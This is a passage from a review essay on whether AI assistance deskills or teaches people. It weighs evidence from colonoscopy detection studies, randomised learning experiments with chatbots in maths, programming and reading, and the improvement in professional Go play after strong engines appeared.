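Every centre introduced AI, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened that winter without it. This matters more because doctors using AI found an adenoma in only 25.3% of patients (186 of 734), fewer than they had found on their own before AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the rate by 8.1 percentage points. Fewer adenomas among the new patients could explain lower rates both with and without AI, but doctors may also have searched less carefully on AI days because they expected the system to point out polyps.

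Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because working with it had made the doctors worse at colonoscopies without it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this depends on whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had been using AI. She also points out that the Polish data do not include withdrawal time, the time doctors spend examining the bowel as they pull the camera out. Doctors who hurried this step could miss adenomas without being any worse at recognising them.

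### Three years at a Japanese centre

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in doctors' detection without AI at a centre in Japan that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They divided the doctors into high detectors, who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI arrived, and low detectors. In colonoscopies without AI, the high detectors' rate stayed high, and the low detectors' rate did not change significantly.

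| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Four Polish centres | One Japanese centre |
| Period | Six months, 2021–2022 | Three years, 2021–2023 |
| Data collection | From existing records | Planned in advance |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 1,443 | 2,356 |
| Main test for deskilling | Rate before AI compared with rate after | Trend over time |
| Doctors who never used AI | None | None |
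| Result without AI | Fell by 6.0 points | No decline |

The Polish study is better suited to detecting a sudden drop, because it compares doctors' results directly with those from before AI arrived. A trend measured only after AI is in use could miss a drop in the first few weeks. The Japanese study is better suited to detecting a slow decline, but doctors may have improved with practice over three years, which could hide a loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism about practice.

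Okumura and colleagues measured the trend with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises when doctors do better than a target and falls when they do worse. For example, with a target of 25%, each colonoscopy that finds an adenoma could add 0.75 to the total and each one that doesn't could subtract 0.25. A doctor with a detection rate of 40% would then gain 15 points per 100 colonoscopies, and one with a rate of 30% would gain 5. If a doctor's rate fell from 40% to 30%, the total would still rise, but more slowly, so a rising total doesn't prove that a doctor has kept their skill.

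Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that doctors in the Japanese study found significantly more large adenomas and cancers without AI than with it. They suggest that AI may distract doctors by drawing attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group answer that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, so doctors would hardly have needed AI to see them. They think the patients probably differed despite the matching. This is reasonable, but it also weakens their own study, because the patients may have differed in how many adenomas they had as well. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the reply gives 31 cancers without AI, or 1.8%, but 31 out of 2,356 patients is 1.3%.

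An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the Japanese results reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. It also wrongly describes the Polish decline as greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors were highly experienced.

### Norwegian doctors after the AI was removed

Pedersen and colleagues, whose team included one of the Polish study's researchers, tested whether any effect remains once doctors stop using AI. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This rate is easier to collect than the adenoma detection rate because it needs no laboratory test, but it depends on doctors' estimates of size.

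Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study. They found such a polyp in 28.3% of patients before AI (304 of 1,075), 26.7% with AI and 27.2% after AI was removed (284 of 1,045). Three did better at the end than at the beginning, and three did worse. Neither they nor the less experienced doctors showed a significant loss, but the experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points.

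Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. But Okumura's doctors, like the Polish ones, worked both with and without AI throughout the study, and their unaided results did not decline. Whether doctors had stopped using AI therefore cannot explain all three findings.

The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have paid little attention to the AI, which did not improve their results even while it was on. Doctors who ignore a system get as much practice as before. Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Expertise*, interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists and found that most late-career doctors had stopped using such systems, partly because of distracting alerts, while early-career doctors relied on the systems more. A study that finds no deskilling is therefore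 much more informative if it also shows that the doctors relied on the AI.

### Lost, unlearned and unexerted skill

A doctor working without AI may miss an adenoma because she has lost the ability to recognise it. She may still be able to recognise it but search less carefully, because she is used to a system that marks polyps for her. Or she may have trained with AI and never learned to recognise it. A failure to learn cannot explain the Polish results, since the doctors had worked without AI for most of their careers.

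The Polish doctors seem more likely to have reduced their effort than to have lost ability. Osmani doubts that such experienced doctors could lose skill in three months, and suggests that their habits may have changed instead. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had AI, which shows that they searched less actively. That habit might carry over to when they work without AI.

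Bainbridge's explanation also requires a loss of practice, but the Polish doctors still had plenty of practice without AI. After AI was introduced, they did 648 of the study's 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without it, not far below the 795 they had done without it in the earlier period. However, they may also have lost practice when screening stopped.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, suggest that doctors may be reallocating their skill. When AI reliably spots polyps, doctors might pay more attention to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. The letter's writers think this is dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues' reply, printed with the letter, describes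 their study as a source of hypotheses and calls for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

Such a trial could separate lost skill from reduced effort by testing doctors without AI under two conditions, ordinary work and a situation where they have a strong reason to search carefully. For example, they might know that a colleague will repeat the examination straight away. The results should differ as follows:

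| Explanation | Before AI | Ordinary work without AI | Without AI, with a strong reason to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Unexerted skill | Good | Poor | Good |
| Unlearned skill | Not yet acquired | Poor | Poor |

The trial would have to randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months. Randomly assigning only patients would not be enough, because every doctor would then use the AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, researchers would need about 820 colonoscopies in each group, and more to account for differences between doctors. They could also show every doctor the same recorded colonoscopies to remove differences between patients, but this would not test how well a doctor moves the camera.

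Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. This design would work well if the effect of using AI ended as soon as it was switched off. But doctors who started with AI and lost skill would carry that loss into their period without it, which would make the harm look smaller. Assigning each doctor to work either with or without AI, but not both, avoids this problem.

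Finding out whether AI keeps trainees from learning a skill requires comparing trainees who learn with AI and trainees who learn without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, found no trial that later tested the doctors without AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better results in doctors' later independent work after training with AI, but they studied only six doctors and did not assign them at random.

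The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. In their letter, Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI off, which should help doctors who have lost skill through lack of use. It may do little for doctors who search less carefully out of habit, since the Polish doctors already worked without AI on many days. Van de Sande and colleagues also propose that hospitals monitor detection rates with and without AI separately. This might help doctors with that habit more, because a doctor who saw her unaided rate fall would have a reason to search harder.

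## Randomised studies of learning with AI help

Budzyń and colleagues called for randomised trials of whether AI erodes doctors' skill. Such trials are much easier to run with people learning something new, because a beginner can make measurable progress in an hour. In most of these experiments, researchers randomly assign people to practise with or without an AI, then take the AI away and give everyone the same test. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a gap in test scores that is too large to be chance must come from how they practised. A lower score in the AI group usually means that people learned less than they could have, not that they lost a skill.

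Scores during practice with AI help are a poor guide to learning because they mix the learner's work with the AI's. Suppose a student can solve 4 out of 10 equations alone and copies her homework from a chatbot that gets 9 out of 10 right. She scores 90% on the homework but still 40% in the exam. A classmate who struggles through the same homework alone might score 50% on it and 60% in the exam. A teacher who saw only the homework would worry about the classmate instead of her. Yao (2026) makes the same point about adults in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study of 10,419 competitive programmers: two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work although one has learned much more than the other.

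### School mathematics in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023. In each session a teacher explained a topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without laptops, books or notes. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

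One group practised with only their textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, a plain chat with GPT-4. A third used GPT Tutor, which looked the same but had hidden instructions, designed by teachers, to give hints one step at a time rather than the answer. The researchers also gave GPT Tutor the correct solutions.

| Compared with pupils who had no AI | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 48% higher | 127% higher |
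| Exam score without AI | 17% lower | About the same |
| What pupils believed | They had learned as much | They had done better |

These percentages are relative. If pupils without AI had averaged 30 marks out of 100 on both the practice and the exam, those with GPT Base would have averaged about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam.

Most pupils with GPT Base simply asked it for the answer, and its answers were right only 51% of the time. Copying them still raised practice scores, because most pupils would have done worse alone. Deferring to GPT Base was therefore a sensible way to get practice marks, but the pupils did not notice that it prepared them badly for the exam. Pupils with GPT Tutor also misjudged their performance, thinking they had done better in the exam than pupils without AI when they had only matched them.

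Unlike the other program, GPT Tutor withheld answers and had the correct solutions. Comparing the two therefore does not show how much of the harm came from copying answers and how much came from studying incorrect working.

### Fractions, reading and giving up

People can learn less with an AI's help even when its answers are correct. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. Two used fraction problems and the third used reading comprehension questions, and each session took about 13 to 15 minutes. In the fraction experiments, the researchers gave GPT-5 the solution to every problem in advance. In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 12 problems, the harder ones similar to (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). About half had the chatbot in a sidebar and could get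 a solution by typing "answer?". The chatbot then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

People could skip any problem. Their pay did not depend on getting answers right and they lost nothing by guessing, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up. The table shows results for the last three problems, excluding people who failed an attention check or fell below a minimum standard of skill.

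| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, no AI in practice | Solved, AI in practice | Skipped, no AI in practice | Skipped, AI in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 307 | 73% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. To remove people who could not do basic fractions, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, but people with the chatbot could pass by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 25% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, so the comparison group lost many of its weakest members. Under the extreme assumption that everyone excluded would have solved none of the last three problems, both groups would have averaged about 55%.

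Liu and colleagues noticed this problem and corrected it in the second experiment by excluding people based on a short test taken before anyone had access to the AI. The gap in solved problems shrank from 16 percentage points to 6 (p = 0.020), and the difference in skipping could be due to chance (p = 0.24). This experiment was the largest and cleanest of the three, so it gives the best estimate for fractions. The reading experiment found larger differences in both measures, but with far fewer people.

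In all three experiments, the increase in skipping was about half the size of the fall in solved problems. Giving up can therefore explain part of the shortfall, but people who had practised with AI also gave more wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder, but they did not measure this. Annoyance at losing a useful tool might also make people skip problems, and that annoyance could wear off within minutes. The comparison group in the second experiment also lost a sidebar, but it contained only solutions they had already seen, so they had little to miss. Liu and colleagues warn that the effects may build up over months or years of use, but a 15-minute experiment cannot test that.

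### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. More than half of the programmers had been coding for at least seven years. Half of the 52 had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete, correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors, explain what code does and answer questions about the ideas behind Trio.

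The programmers who used AI scored 17% lower (p = 0.010). The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen programmer from the group without AI would outscore one from the AI group about 70% of the time. The AI group was not significantly faster either, partly because some of them spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

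The researchers also watched recordings of everyone's screen and sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three of these, people used the assistant to understand the code, for example by asking only about concepts or by asking it to explain code it had written, and average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, people left more of the thinking to the assistant, and the averages ranged from 24% to 39%. The difference is large, but the AI group had only 26 people, about four per pattern, and better programmers may be more inclined to ask about concepts.

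Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as they could, which encourages people to hand over the work. They left code writing out of the quiz so that scores would not depend on syntax errors, which an AI or a web search can easily fix. The quiz instead tested skills that people need to check an AI's code. Someone who cannot find errors in unfamiliar code has little choice but to accept what the assistant produces, so people who defer while learning may later be less able to judge when they should defer.

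### Two experiments in which students learned more

Two experiments with university students had the opposite result. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Half could use any AI tools they liked and had a ChatGPT account open. Two supervisors in each room watched for rule-breaking. The students then took a short test without AI, and nearly all returned about a week later for another test and essay, again without AI.

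On the first test, students without AI got 56.3% right, and those allowed to use it did 6.7 percentage points better. A week later, students without AI got 49.5% right, and the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead. Each gain equals 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. These figures include the third of the AI group who never opened ChatGPT, so the effect on those who used it was probably larger.

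The AI group also wrote somewhat better essays a week later, with significantly higher marks for style and relevance to the question. Their gains in accuracy, use of evidence, organisation and overall quality could be due to chance, so the essays are weaker evidence than the tests.

Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules of the first test, by 12.6 percentage points from a base of 4.9%. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this rule-breaking explains at most about a third of the gain on that test. It cannot explain the gain on a different test a week later.

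Experience with the AI seems to have made these students more realistic about it. Those who had the AI guessed that it had raised their own score on the later test by 3.8 points, close to the true figure, while those who did not have it guessed that it would have raised theirs by 25. The Turkish pupils misjudged AI's effect even though they had used it, so experience alone does not guarantee a realistic estimate.

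In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 students in Berlin 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook for a paid test. Some had only the text. Others could also question an AI tutor, which drew its answers from the course material, either throughout or only after reading alone for 10 minutes. Students with the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those without it. Those who had to wait scored 0.13 higher, which could be due to chance, although the researchers had predicted that this group would do best. The evidence that waiting was worse than having the tutor throughout is fairly weak (p = 0.066), but there is no sign that waiting helped. Students who had to wait sent a burst of long questions as soon as they could use the tutor, whereas the others turned to it gradually as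 they read.

The two experiments seem to give conflicting results about who benefits most. Fischer and colleagues found the largest gains among students who had done badly on an earlier economics test, while Contractor and Reyes found the smallest gains among students with the lowest grades and admission test scores. Both findings could be right, because a student can be new to economics and still be good at studying. In Fischer and colleagues' experiment, the gains were also concentrated among students who said they were less prone to procrastination and distraction.

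### Why matching is weaker than random assignment

Researchers can randomly decide who has access to an AI, but people then choose how much to use it. In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) used matching to try to measure the effect of heavy use. Their 132 participants used logical clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone at first, then for 20 minutes during which some could ask an AI for help, and then alone again. The AI was always right and revealed the positions of either one or three objects.

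Wu and colleagues paired each AI user with someone who had not used AI and had been about as fast and accurate at the start. In the final phase, the 24 heavy users, who had asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles, placed an average of 4.15 objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle, while their matched peers placed 4.99 correctly and took 78 seconds. The 36 light users were about as fast as their peers and, if anything, slightly more accurate (4.95 compared with 4.61, p = 0.08).

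Matching makes people similar only in the things researchers match on, so it can't establish that a little help is harmless and a lot is harmful. For example, two people might do equally well at the start, but one gets bored, asks for help on most of the puzzles and barely tries in the final phase, while the other stays interested. A researcher who compared them would attribute to the AI a difference that boredom had caused.

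Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows that this problem can be large. Of the people who had the chatbot, 12% said they never used it, so they had practised without help, like the comparison group. The two groups had similar scores on the starting test, but the non-users solved 89% of the final problems and the comparison group solved 77%. The AI can hardly have taught the non-users anything, so they were probably more able or more determined in ways that the starting test's three easy questions did not reveal. The same kind of difference may explain some of the gap between people who used the chatbot for answers (65%) and those who used it for hints (76%).

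The result is milder when we compare the groups as Wu and colleagues randomly assigned them. People whose AI revealed three objects did about as well afterwards as people with no AI. Those whose AI revealed one object did somewhat worse, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.08).

A better way to study the amount of use is to randomise something that changes it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up with 124 people that varied the penalty for requesting help. People who lost 0.1 points per request asked 6.7 times on average, and those who lost 0.18 points asked 3.3 times. Between the first and last phases, the speed at which people placed objects correctly rose by 1.95 objects per minute without AI, 1.66 with the higher penalty and 1.32 with the lower penalty. This is the order we would expect if help hinders learning, but the difference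 between the no-AI and lower-penalty groups was only weakly significant. At the end, the three groups were equally accurate, but the lower-penalty group took 112 seconds per puzzle and the no-AI group took 92.

The follow-up also measured how much assisted scores overstate later performance. When Wu and colleagues predicted final performance from the middle phase, they overestimated AI users by 0.22 objects per minute, about 6% of those users' actual final performance. The error was probably small because each request revealed only one object in six. A chatbot that solves the entire problem could produce a much larger error.

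### What separates helpful from harmful use

The table shows the main results on a common scale. The figure for Turkey comes from Contractor and Reyes's comparison of experiments.

| Experiment | What the AI could do | What the test required | Effect on unaided score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Solve the practice problems | Solving similar problems | −0.19 |
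| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Solve the practice problems | Solving similar problems | −0.19 |
| Shen and Tamkin | Write the code | Understanding the code | −0.74 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Explain the topic and draft the essay | Knowing facts and concepts | +0.27 |
| Fischer and colleagues, tutor throughout | Explain the textbook | Knowing what the textbook said | +0.34 |

In the studies where people learned less, the AI could do the exercise that was supposed to teach them. Fischer's students only had to understand a text, so they had no exercise to give the AI. Contractor and Reyes's students could have the AI write the essay, but the tests asked about the topic, and students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes see a similar pattern in 22 other estimates from 13 experiments. The average effect was positive, at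 0.18 standard deviations, and the losses often came from settings where the AI could do the practice for the learner.

Differences in motivation are another possible explanation. The university students knew they would be tested and could earn money by doing well, while Liu's participants had no such reason to try. But the Turkish exam counted towards pupils' grades, and those who had used GPT Base still did worse.

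In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the effect of handing over the work is clearest in the essays. Students who had the AI do the work wrote much better essays than the comparison group while they had access to it (by 0.54 standard deviations), but a week later the advantage had gone (0.02). Students who mainly had the AI explain things showed almost no advantage at first (0.05) and a somewhat larger one later (0.22), though the later figure could be due to chance. On the later test the two groups differed less, with gains of 0.19 and 0.29. These students chose how to use the AI, so the comparison has the same weakness as matching.

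It also matters who controls the help, but limits on the AI can work in different ways. GPT Tutor limited what pupils could get, which prevented the harm that GPT Base did. Fischer and colleagues limited only when students could ask, and the tutor answered just as fully after the 10 minutes. A delay still lets students copy an answer later, and it may interrupt someone who has a good question. A 12-week chess training programme has also compared tips given unprompted by the system with help on request. Another option is to ask people to restrain themselves. In *Beyond Access*, Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026) trained statistics students in Tehran to ask for reasoning and hints, and the students did so more often than others with the same chatbot. But only 37 students remained in the analysis, and before comparing scores the researchers regrouped four of the AI users by how they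 had behaved, so the study cannot show that the training improved learning.

All the losses in the table come from tests taken in the same session as the practice, so these experiments don't show whether the losses last. The gap between the groups might close as both forget, or widen if later lessons build on what one group never learned. The evidence for lasting gains is slightly better, since Contractor and Reyes tested students after a week and cite two other experiments that found benefits after a day and after a week. None of these tests came months later, when a pupil might need fractions for algebra or a programmer might have to repair code written with an assistant.

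The experiments also fixed the time people spent studying, or at least gave them little reason to stop early. Contractor and Reyes point out that their result is a gain per hour, and that students outside the laboratory often use AI to finish sooner. Those students may learn less overall even if they understand the topic faster. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that an analysis of millions of interactions on the mathematics platform ALEKS suggests many students now complete assignments faster while learning less. That study did not randomly assign anyone to use AI, but its students could choose when to stop studying.

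## What professional Go records show

In most of these experiments, students used AI for no more than a few hours. Go professionals have trained with it for years, but tournaments ban engines during games. Their tournament games are therefore a kind of unaided test, and the records go back to long before any strong engine existed.

### The game and the engines

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of it. Stones never move, but a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it. Games usually start in the corners, with standard sequences that players have refined over centuries. Nobody can learn a whole game this way, because there are too many possible sequences. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) gives a count of more than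 94 quadrillion ways to play the first seven moves.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Lee had expected to win all five. Professionals could not study with AlphaGo, because DeepMind had published only a scientific article about it. In February 2017 an update to the free program Leela adopted similar methods and made it stronger than any human, which gave professionals a program they could study with. Leela Zero and KataGo followed. For any position, these engines show several good moves, the estimated chance of winning after each and the likely continuation, but they do not explain why a move is good.

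### Seventy years of moves graded by KataGo

An engine can also grade games that people played decades before it existed. In 2023, Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. They looked at the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, KataGo chose its own best alternative and estimated the player's chance of winning after both. The quality index is

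quality = 100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the player's move)

If KataGo's move would leave the player with a 52% chance and the actual move leaves 49%, the move scores 97.

Shin and colleagues found that, after allowing for differences between players, the quality of moves changed little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply. They had not expected the earlier trend to be so flat. The first ten moves, however, seem to have improved slightly in the 1980s and then got worse again. Players may have found better openings and dropped them because they could not tell how good those openings were.

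The novelty index measures how early a game departs from all earlier games in the database. It is 60 minus the number of the first move that makes the sequence new, so a game that becomes new at move 10 scores 50. Scores should fall over time because each year adds more old games to match. They did fall until strong engines arrived, and then they jumped.

Shin and colleagues then asked whether the new moves were also better. The table shows average move quality in points, compared with ordinary moves before AI.

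| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

New moves used to be clearly worse than ordinary ones and are now only slightly worse. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* overstates this improvement by reporting that new moves came to contribute more to quality than known moves.

These figures give limited support to the idea in the paper's title, that AI improved decisions by increasing novelty. Only one move in each game counts as new, so new moves account for about 3% of the total improvement over the first 60 moves. However, every later move also belongs to a sequence nobody had played before, and the analysis classifies those later moves as ordinary. Novelty could therefore matter more than the 3% suggests, but this comparison cannot show how much.

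### Whether players only memorised the engine's moves

A professional could raise both scores by memorising an engine's moves without understanding them. Shin and colleagues tested for this in several ways.

The researchers first removed every move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total. The quality of the remaining moves also rose. This rules out the simplest explanation, that players only copied KataGo's first choice, but engines display several good moves, and a player may have studied with a different program that ranked another move first. Someone who had memorised an engine's second choice, or just a list of old moves to avoid, would also have improved on this test.

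Later moves are harder to memorise. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a board position that nobody had recorded, yet the quality of moves 21 to 50 still rose. This is better evidence of skill than improvement in earlier moves, although a new board can contain familiar parts. A player may have memorised a sequence for the lower left corner and use it correctly when the other three corners are unfamiliar.

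Shin and colleagues also looked at how players replied when an opponent deviated from KataGo's preferred moves. Suppose both players follow KataGo's choices for several moves and then White plays something else. If Black had memorised only the ideal sequence, Black's next move should be no better than it would have been before AI. These replies improved too. But players can enter likely deviations into the engine while preparing and learn the answers, so the test is most convincing for rare deviations.

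The rise in novelty remained when Shin and colleagues counted only new moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It also remained when they added 600,000 moves from an engine's games against itself and dated them just before strong engines arrived, so that a copied engine opening would no longer count as new. At 60 moves per game, that is about 10,000 games, a small sample of what players could have seen in years of private study.

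Together, the tests make it very unlikely that professionals were just repeating whole openings from memory, but they are weaker evidence against memorised fragments. Many players have probably learned something between memorisation and understanding, such as which corner shapes tend to be good, that they can apply on a new board without being able to say why it works.

### Who improved, and at which stage

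Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision‐making?*, studied a shorter period in more detail. They used Leela Zero to grade 749,190 moves, the first 30 from each of 24,973 games between 2015 and 2019, by 1,241 professionals. (An early draft from 2021 gave slightly different totals.)

Before February 2017, each move lowered a player's chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's best move. Afterwards the loss was 0.756 points smaller, a fall of about 31%. A player makes 15 of the first 30 moves, so the total loss in the opening fell from about 37 points to 26. Opponents were losing a similar amount, so nobody noticed the losses. The improvement grew from about 0.2 points in the first quarter after the release to as much as 1.3 points later. Players also chose the engine's favourite move more often and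 made about a third fewer serious errors.

The improvement was greatest in the opening. Choi and colleagues found that players under 27 gained 0.203 points more per move than older players over the first 30 moves, but only 0.050 more over the first 180. These figures imply an extra gain of about 0.02 points per move after move 30, about a tenth of the extra gain in the opening.

Choi and colleagues suggest that engines help most in the opening because players are least certain what to do there. Their earlier draft, *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021), offers repetition as another explanation. A professional who plays 100 practice games with an engine will see similar openings 100 times, but most later positions only once. If repetition explains the difference, players have learned a good deal from engines about familiar positions but much less about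 how to play in general.

Weaker professionals gained slightly more than the strongest. The quality of play improved by up to 49% among the bottom fifth of players and up to 45% among the top tenth. Younger players also won 58.5% of their games against older ones after the release, up from 53.1% before. With other differences held constant, the gain was 2.4 percentage points, and better opening moves accounted for about a fifth of it. Part of the rest may be unrelated to engines, since a 20-year-old is more likely than a 50-year-old to improve over three years.

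All professionals could get the new engines at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without access. Choi and colleagues also had no records of who used an engine or how much. They therefore compared groups that probably differed in use. In the 2021 draft, Chinese and South Korean players improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than Japanese players, who had shown less interest in AlphaGo. Japanese players studied with engines too, so this comparison probably understates the effect of using them.

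The researchers also looked at Crazy Stone, a program released in 2015 that was much weaker than professionals, and found that professionals' play did not improve after its release. This makes it less likely that players got better simply because they could practise more against a computer. The timing of the improvement, after a flat trend over the previous 66 years, makes strong engines by far the most likely cause.

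### Fewer corner patterns

The same researchers also found a drawback, a loss of variety in corner openings. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021 and identified the first eight alternating moves in the first corner the players contested. For about 15 years, the four most common patterns of each year made up 8% to 13% of play. After engines arrived, their share rose to as much as 37%. The most common pattern of the new era had hardly ever appeared before 2017 and soon reached 18.7%.

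They also used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. Here it is the sum of the squares of each pattern's share of games, which equals the chance that two games picked at random have the same pattern. If players use four patterns equally often, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. If one pattern grows to 70% and the other three shrink to 10% each, it rises to 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. In professional Go, the index rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

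The best players converged most on the same patterns. By 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of play among the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% among the bottom tenth. *The dual edges of AI* suggests that the best players understand the engine's moves better and know how to follow them up. But they may also spend more time on preparation, or face opponents who are better at punishing an inferior opening. These explanations are all consistent with the finding that weaker players' moves improved slightly more, because a weaker player has more bad moves to eliminate and can do so without adopting the popular patterns.

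Professionals followed authorities before Go engines existed. Beheim describes an eighth move that became popular in the late 1980s and had a respectable record of wins. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, judged it poor, and it soon vanished from professional play. With an engine, all players can see the same authoritative evaluation of every move.

Beheim himself found a much smaller effect of AI. He analysed 118,348 games from 1600 to 2024 and describes AI's influence on openings as a "modest, short-lived disruption". However, he studied only the first two moves, and games that start in the usual corners can differ completely after that. He also found that variety rose and fell long before AI. Many new openings appeared in the early twentieth century, and variety declined during the Cold War. The recent decline came as professionals merged from many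 small groups of regular opponents into a few large ones, which could reduce variety even without engines. This gradual change is unlikely to explain the sudden jump in corner patterns, which had been stable until 2017.

### How play can be both newer and more uniform

Shin and colleagues found more novelty, and Choi and colleagues found less variety. These results are compatible because novelty is a game's difference from earlier games, while variety is its difference from other games of the same year. If all professionals replace their old openings with the same new one, their games become less like earlier games and more like each other's.

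Suppose professionals play 100 games a year and use each of 20 familiar corner patterns in five of them. The concentration index is 20 × 0.05² = 0.05. An engine then recommends a new pattern, and the next year professionals play it in 60 games and each of the old ones in two. The index rises to 0.6² + 20 × 0.02² = 0.37. Most of those 60 games may still count as highly novel, because Shin's index covers the whole board and the players combine the new pattern with different moves elsewhere.

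Variety may also have moved to later in the game. Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less of their time on standard corner patterns and more on the stages that follow, where they cannot prepare with an engine. An index of the first eight moves in one corner would not measure any increase in variety after those moves.

A professional who wants to win has little reason to play an inferior opening just to be different. But the loss of variety can matter if an engine underrates an opening, because players are less likely to discover the mistake when hardly anyone plays that opening.

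### More of the board left unsettled

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examines play beyond the opening. Go players constantly have to decide whether to make a group of stones safe or leave it at risk and play elsewhere. The more groups they leave unsettled, the more one move can affect several parts of the board.

Cerioli and colleagues used KataGo's forecast of who will end up controlling each point to measure "strategic tension", which is high when many parts of the board depend on each other. They had KataGo repeat the forecast many times, each time after adding a stone at a random empty point. Two parts of the board count as strongly linked if the forecasts for both tend to shift when a stone is added, especially if the parts are close together. Strategic tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths.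 If every link has a strength of 1, two linked parts score 1, three parts in a chain score 1.41, and three parts that are all linked to each other score 2.

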